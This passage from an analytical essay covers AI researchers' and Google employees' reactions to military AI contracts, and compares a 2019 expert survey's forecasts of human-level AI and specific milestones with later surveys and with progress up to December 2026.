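Maven was closer to surveillance than to an autonomous weapon, and only 41% of respondents opposed surveillance work in general. The higher support for Google's exit from Maven may partly reflect the wording of the question, which included employees' ethical concerns but no argument for keeping the contract. People may also find it easier to approve of a company's past decision than to oppose a whole line of research. Respondents most opposed to autonomous weapons were also the most likely to support Google's exit.

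### What staff did when Google returned to military work

After Maven, Google published AI principles, which EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) describes as a response to the outcry. They listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google removed that passage in February 2025. When Love, Solon and Alba asked for comment for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025), a spokesperson pointed them to a company blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development.

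In April 2026 Google was negotiating to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. More than 600 employees, some of them from Google DeepMind, asked the chief executive to refuse, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* quoted them as writing, "We feel that our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility". Zhang and colleagues had given much the same reason for surveying researchers.

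Google signed the agreement anyway. Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the agreement allows any lawful use. The agreement also states that the technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts said this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures.

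Other companies faced similar disputes. OpenAI's Pentagon deal prompted dissent among its staff and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Anthropic refused the "all lawful purposes" terms, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic was challenging the label in court when Nolan wrote in May.

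Google staff did most of the things on the survey's list:

- **Expressing concern and resigning:** Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, lobbied senior managers against the deal, criticized it publicly once Google had signed, and then left, as he recounts in Turner, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*.
- **Avoiding work:** Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the contract. She resigned in October over the company's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*.
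- **Other resignations:** A Google director left in June, as Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported. Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, left in October. He said that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese summary of BBC reporting.

Google told the BBC that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles, gives staff safe ways to raise concerns and has strict policies against retaliation.

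These cases show that some researchers act as the survey's respondents said they would, but not whether 31% was about right. Signing a letter corresponds to the petition item, which 45% chose, not to resignation. The news reports also don't give the number of AI researchers who knew about the deal. A thousand signatures would be half of 2,000 such researchers but only 5% of 20,000, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many staff hadn't heard of it. Resignations are also hard to count, because people may threaten to leave in private or leave without giving a reason.

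The situations also differed, because respondents imagined their employer deciding to develop autonomous weapons, whereas Google agreed to supply general-purpose models for a wide range of military uses. The 11% who would resign or threaten to resign over surveillance work, or the 2% who would do so over logistics, may be as good a comparison as the 31% over autonomous weapons. Employees who stayed at Google after it dropped its pledge in 2025 may also object less to military work than the conference authors surveyed in 2019 did.

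The survey measured which actions researchers said they would take, but not whether those actions would succeed. Google yielded to staff opposition in 2018 but not in 2026. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had since weakened tech workers' bargaining power. She also said that Google had made it harder for staff to organize by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven.

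## Forecasts of AI progress and how they have turned out

In the pooled 2019 answers, the estimated chance of human-level machine intelligence was 5% by 2030, 10% by 2034, 18% by 2040, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2107.

| Group and target | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample in 2019, human-level | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |
| All respondents in 2016, high-level | 2032 | 2058 | 2106 |
| Panel in 2019, high-level | 2042 | 2076 | 2134 |
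| The same panel members in 2016, high-level | 2037 | 2062 | 2105 |

The dates in the first two rows are nearly the same, which Zhang and colleagues read as a sign of stable opinion. But the 2019 definition was easier to meet, so the similar dates suggest that expectations had, if anything, shifted later.

The panel's 49 members answered the same question in 2016 and 2019, and the date by which their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence also became later, by 14 years. The change was not statistically significant (p was about 0.1), and it came almost entirely from the 22 members who gave probabilities for fixed periods. Their median estimate of the chance within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The other 27 gave dates for fixed probabilities, and their answers barely changed. Their median 50% date was 47 years away in 2016 (about 2063) and 40 years away in 2019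 (about 2059). Twenty-two people are too few to show that researchers in general had become more sceptical.

### How much the wording moved the dates

In the main sample, people who gave dates for fixed probabilities expected human-level machine intelligence much sooner than people who gave probabilities for fixed years. In a regression on the logarithm of the number of years until each person saw a 50% chance of it, the fixed-probabilities framing had a coefficient of −0.57.

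The paper reports this as 57% shorter, which misreads the coefficient. On a logarithmic scale, −0.57 means multiplying the number of years by e^−0.57, or about 0.57, so the wait is about 43% shorter. A forecast of 60 years under one framing would be about 34 under the other. The paper makes the same mistake in saying that respondents with first degrees from Asia gave dates 49% sooner than those with first degrees from North America, when the coefficients imply a little under 40%.

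Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites these results to add that none would remain statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This caveat matters less for framing than for the other predictors, because the team assigned the framings at random and the effect has appeared in every survey of the series. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that the forecast date for a 50% chance was 17 years away when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities.

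Respondents' forecasts for human-level machine intelligence had no detectable connection with their forecasts for specific milestones, such as AI folding laundry or writing a bestseller. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest connection, but it gives little reason to trust someone's date for human-level AI just because their milestone forecasts came true.

### Good or bad for humanity

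The survey asked respondents to assume such machines would one day exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The table compares the median answers with those from 2016 and from the 2022 survey by AI Impacts.

| Outcome | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 15% |
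| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad (for example, human extinction) | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Mean answer for "extremely bad" | 9% | 7% | 14% |

The median respondent in 2019 gave a 2% probability to an extremely bad outcome. The survey gave extinction only as an example of such an outcome, so the 2% is not a forecast of extinction alone. The mean was 7% because a minority gave much higher figures. At the other extreme, 11% of respondents put a combined 100% on the two good outcomes, which Zhang and colleagues thought might show overconfidence.

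The 2019 figures are lower than those for 2016 and 2022, but most respondents in 2019 were judging human-level machine intelligence, the less demanding target. Panel members, who judged the 2016 version, were slightly less optimistic on average, though the difference was not significant. In 2022 the median was 5%, as in 2016, but the mean had risen from 9% to 14%, so pessimistic answers had become more common or more extreme. A quarter of the 2022 respondents said 0%, and 48% said at least 10%.

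Answers to questions about extinction also depend on wording. In 2022, AI Impacts asked one group for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control AI, and the median answer was 10%, even though a narrower event cannot be more likely. In 2023, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. Still, 68% of respondents that year thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

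### Forecasts of specific milestones

Each milestone in the 2019 survey received an average of 36.5 forecasts. The 2016 survey had asked when a milestone would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could reach it within a year if it tried. In 2019 the team instead asked when somebody would achieve the milestone and make it public. Public achievement is easier to check than feasibility and normally comes later.

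Despite the stricter test, the 2019 survey gave earlier 50% dates for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys. Zhang and colleagues argued that an earlier date under a stricter test must mean that beliefs had changed, but that conclusion is too strong.

The count depends on how the team pooled the answers. With the originally planned method, which averages everyone's probabilities, only seven of the 18 dates moved earlier, according to the paper's supplement.

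The team had also changed the periods in the fixed-years questions from 10, 20 and 50 years to 1, 5 and 10. The forecast date for grouping images of unfamiliar objects, for example, moved from 2034.8 to 2025.4 (the paper gives dates as decimals, so this is about May 2025). The median answer to the fixed-probabilities question, which had kept the same form, was 4.5 years in 2016 and 5 years in 2019, so the whole shift came from people who answered the fixed-years question. Ten years was the shortest period they saw in 2016 and the longest in 2019, which may have made it feel longer in 2019.

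Three large changes in the forecasts appear under both pooling methods and both framings. Compared with respondents in 2016, those in 2019 expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest 29 years sooner, write a bestselling novel 25 years sooner, and prove publishable theorems 12 years sooner.

By January 2022, the forecasts looked slightly too optimistic, if anything. The 2016 answers implied that about four milestones would have been reached by then, and two had been. The program Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, and DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a set of Atari games in 2020. The 2019 answers implied 1.65 milestones, and one had been reached. Both shortfalls were well within the range that chance would produce.

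### The milestones in December 2026

The picture has changed a great deal since then. The table gives the 50% dates from 2019 beside what had happened by December 2026.

| Milestone | Requirement | 50% date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Beat the best human players in the game's AI competition | 2022.8 | Never properly tested; unmet in mid-2022 |
| Software flaw | Machine learning finds a serious flaw in widely used software, mainly by reading its code | 2024.8 | Met on time |
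| Laundry | Fold as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 2026.2 | Never properly tested; date has passed |
| Hacking final | An autonomous system beats the best human team at DEF CON, where the humans make little use of AI | 2027.9 | Open |
| Python | Write concise, readable code for simple algorithms, given a specification and examples | 2028.3 | Met early |
| Driving | Drive more safely and efficiently than the median human in a wide range of conditions | 2028.8 | Open, but close on safety |
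| Putnam | Match the best human entrants | 2030.6 | Met early |
| Top-40 song | Produce a complete audio file that reaches the US Top 40 | 2031.2 | Open |
| Bestseller | Write a novel that reaches the New York Times list | 2034.1 | Open |
| Theorems | Routinely and autonomously devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2044.1 | Proofs met early; devising theorems not properly tested |

"Open" means that no publicly confirmed success is known, which is weaker evidence than a failed attempt.

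Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their model scored 118 out of 120 on the problems from the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition, where the top human score was 90. This result came nearly five years earlier than forecast in 2019 and more than 30 years earlier than forecast in 2016.

The theorem milestone was the most distant on the 2019 list. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication, a measure of how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers, is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. Another proof made with AI appeared the same month, for the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. These results far exceed the standard of a publishable proof. But the milestone also requires AI to choose its own theorems and work autonomously, and people had posed both problems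 long before.

Later forecasters missed this too. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years and to solve long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, in 27 years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could write short Python functions from written descriptions, and it solved 67% of the problems in a standard test. The survey's coding milestone names quicksort, a sorting method that appears in many textbooks, so a language model can reproduce it without working it out from examples. The milestone's wording allows this, though the survey's designers may not have intended it.

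The forecast date for AI finding a software flaw was almost exactly right. On 1 November 2024, Google's Big Sleep team announced in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that its AI agent had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. The developers fixed the flaw before it reached an official release, so someone could dispute whether it was serious. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, the computer scientist Dawn Song wrote that leading AI agents can discover and exploit flaws in real software, which leaves less room for dispute.

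The DEF CON milestone is harder to judge. An autonomous program called Mayhem entered the contest's 2016 final and came last. AI systems are far better now, but the milestone requires human opponents who make little use of AI, and such teams may become rare before anyone runs a fair match.

Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with human crash rates on similar roads, and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries. This is strong evidence on safety where Waymo operates, but the driving milestone also covers efficiency and a wide range of conditions, and it compares the car with the median driver. Average crash rates include the worst drivers, so beating the average is easier than beating the median.

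Robots have folded laundry in public demonstrations, including one by the company Physical Intelligence in 2024, but a demonstration doesn't show that a robot matches a shop employee's speed and quality. Respondents in both surveys had expected the Angry Birds milestone to be met first. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that it might already be feasible but that no large organisation had tried to meet it. Academic laboratories, which typically have less computing power, had won the Angry Birds competition in most years. The competition's organisers, however, suspected that success was not yet feasible.

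**Songs and novels.** The song "Walk My Walk", credited to an AI-generated act, topped an American chart of country music downloads in November 2025, but that chart counts far fewer listeners than the Top 40. A bestselling novel written by AI might go unnoticed if its named author didn't disclose it. Reaching either milestone also depends on marketing and on whether audiences want such work.

AI has therefore met the forecasts for mathematics and code on time or early, while the physical tasks remain unproven. Respondents in 2019 had expected nearly the reverse order, placing laundry six years away and theorems 24 years away. One plausible reason is that a computer can check a proof or run a program many thousands of times during training, whereas a robot has to handle real cloth. But ten milestones are a small sample, and the physical tasks had less time to come early because their forecast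 dates were nearer. The driving forecast, due in late 2028, could still be right.

### Later forecasts of human-level AI

Forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence changed little for several years after 2019 and then quickly became earlier. In AI Impacts' survey in the summer of 2022, which used the 2016 definition, researchers forecast a 50% chance of it by 2059. (AI Impacts later restated this as 2060, after small changes to its code and data cleaning.) In October 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047.

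The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among authors from the old and new venues, so the wider sample does not explain the 13-year change. Even the later of the survey's two framings gave a date 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined 2022 figure. The 2023 respondents also gave an earlier date than the 2019 respondents did, and for a harder target, which makes the shift look larger. But when the survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116.

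*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the 2023 survey was still the most recent large expert survey in early 2026, and that prediction markets and models based on computing power suggested artificial general intelligence would arrive in the 2030s. Results from smaller and newer forecasting exercises vary widely.

In April and May 2026, a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other experts forecast when "artificial general intelligence" would arrive (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The definition required a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 2050. Superforecasters, people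 with strong records in forecasting competitions, gave 2047.

The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system existed, assuming they would do so before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so an overall 50% chance corresponds to a conditional chance of 62.5% (50 divided by 80). The experts' conditional dates were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for 75%, which puts the overall 50% date around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians, but it is much closer to the 2019 respondents' forecast than the headline date is, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work.

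A 2025 survey of a very different group defined human-level AI as AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. The respondents' median date for it was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals, and reports that three-quarters of them put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. Their views are closer to those of people who work on AI safety than to those of conference authors in general.

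| Survey | Who answered | Target | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 survey | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Over 90% of paid tasks | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | Every task, and more cheaply | 2059 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors from six venues | Every task, and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Mainly junior AI professionals | Every cognitive task | 2030 |
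| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | Nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

Forecasters who expect human-level AI sooner have recently been more accurate. The 2025 group's forecasts of benchmark scores were about right. The expert panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in early May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Accurate benchmark forecasts over a year or two are still limited evidence about human-level AI, particularly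 as the 2019 survey found no connection between the two kinds of forecast.

Some specialist forecasters have since moved their predicted dates much earlier. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. But by November, everyone who wrote the group's next update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These dates do not show how far the conference authors surveyed in 2019 would have moved theirs, because both groups are small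 and follow AI closely. Replacing AI researchers is also a narrower task than doing nearly all paid work.
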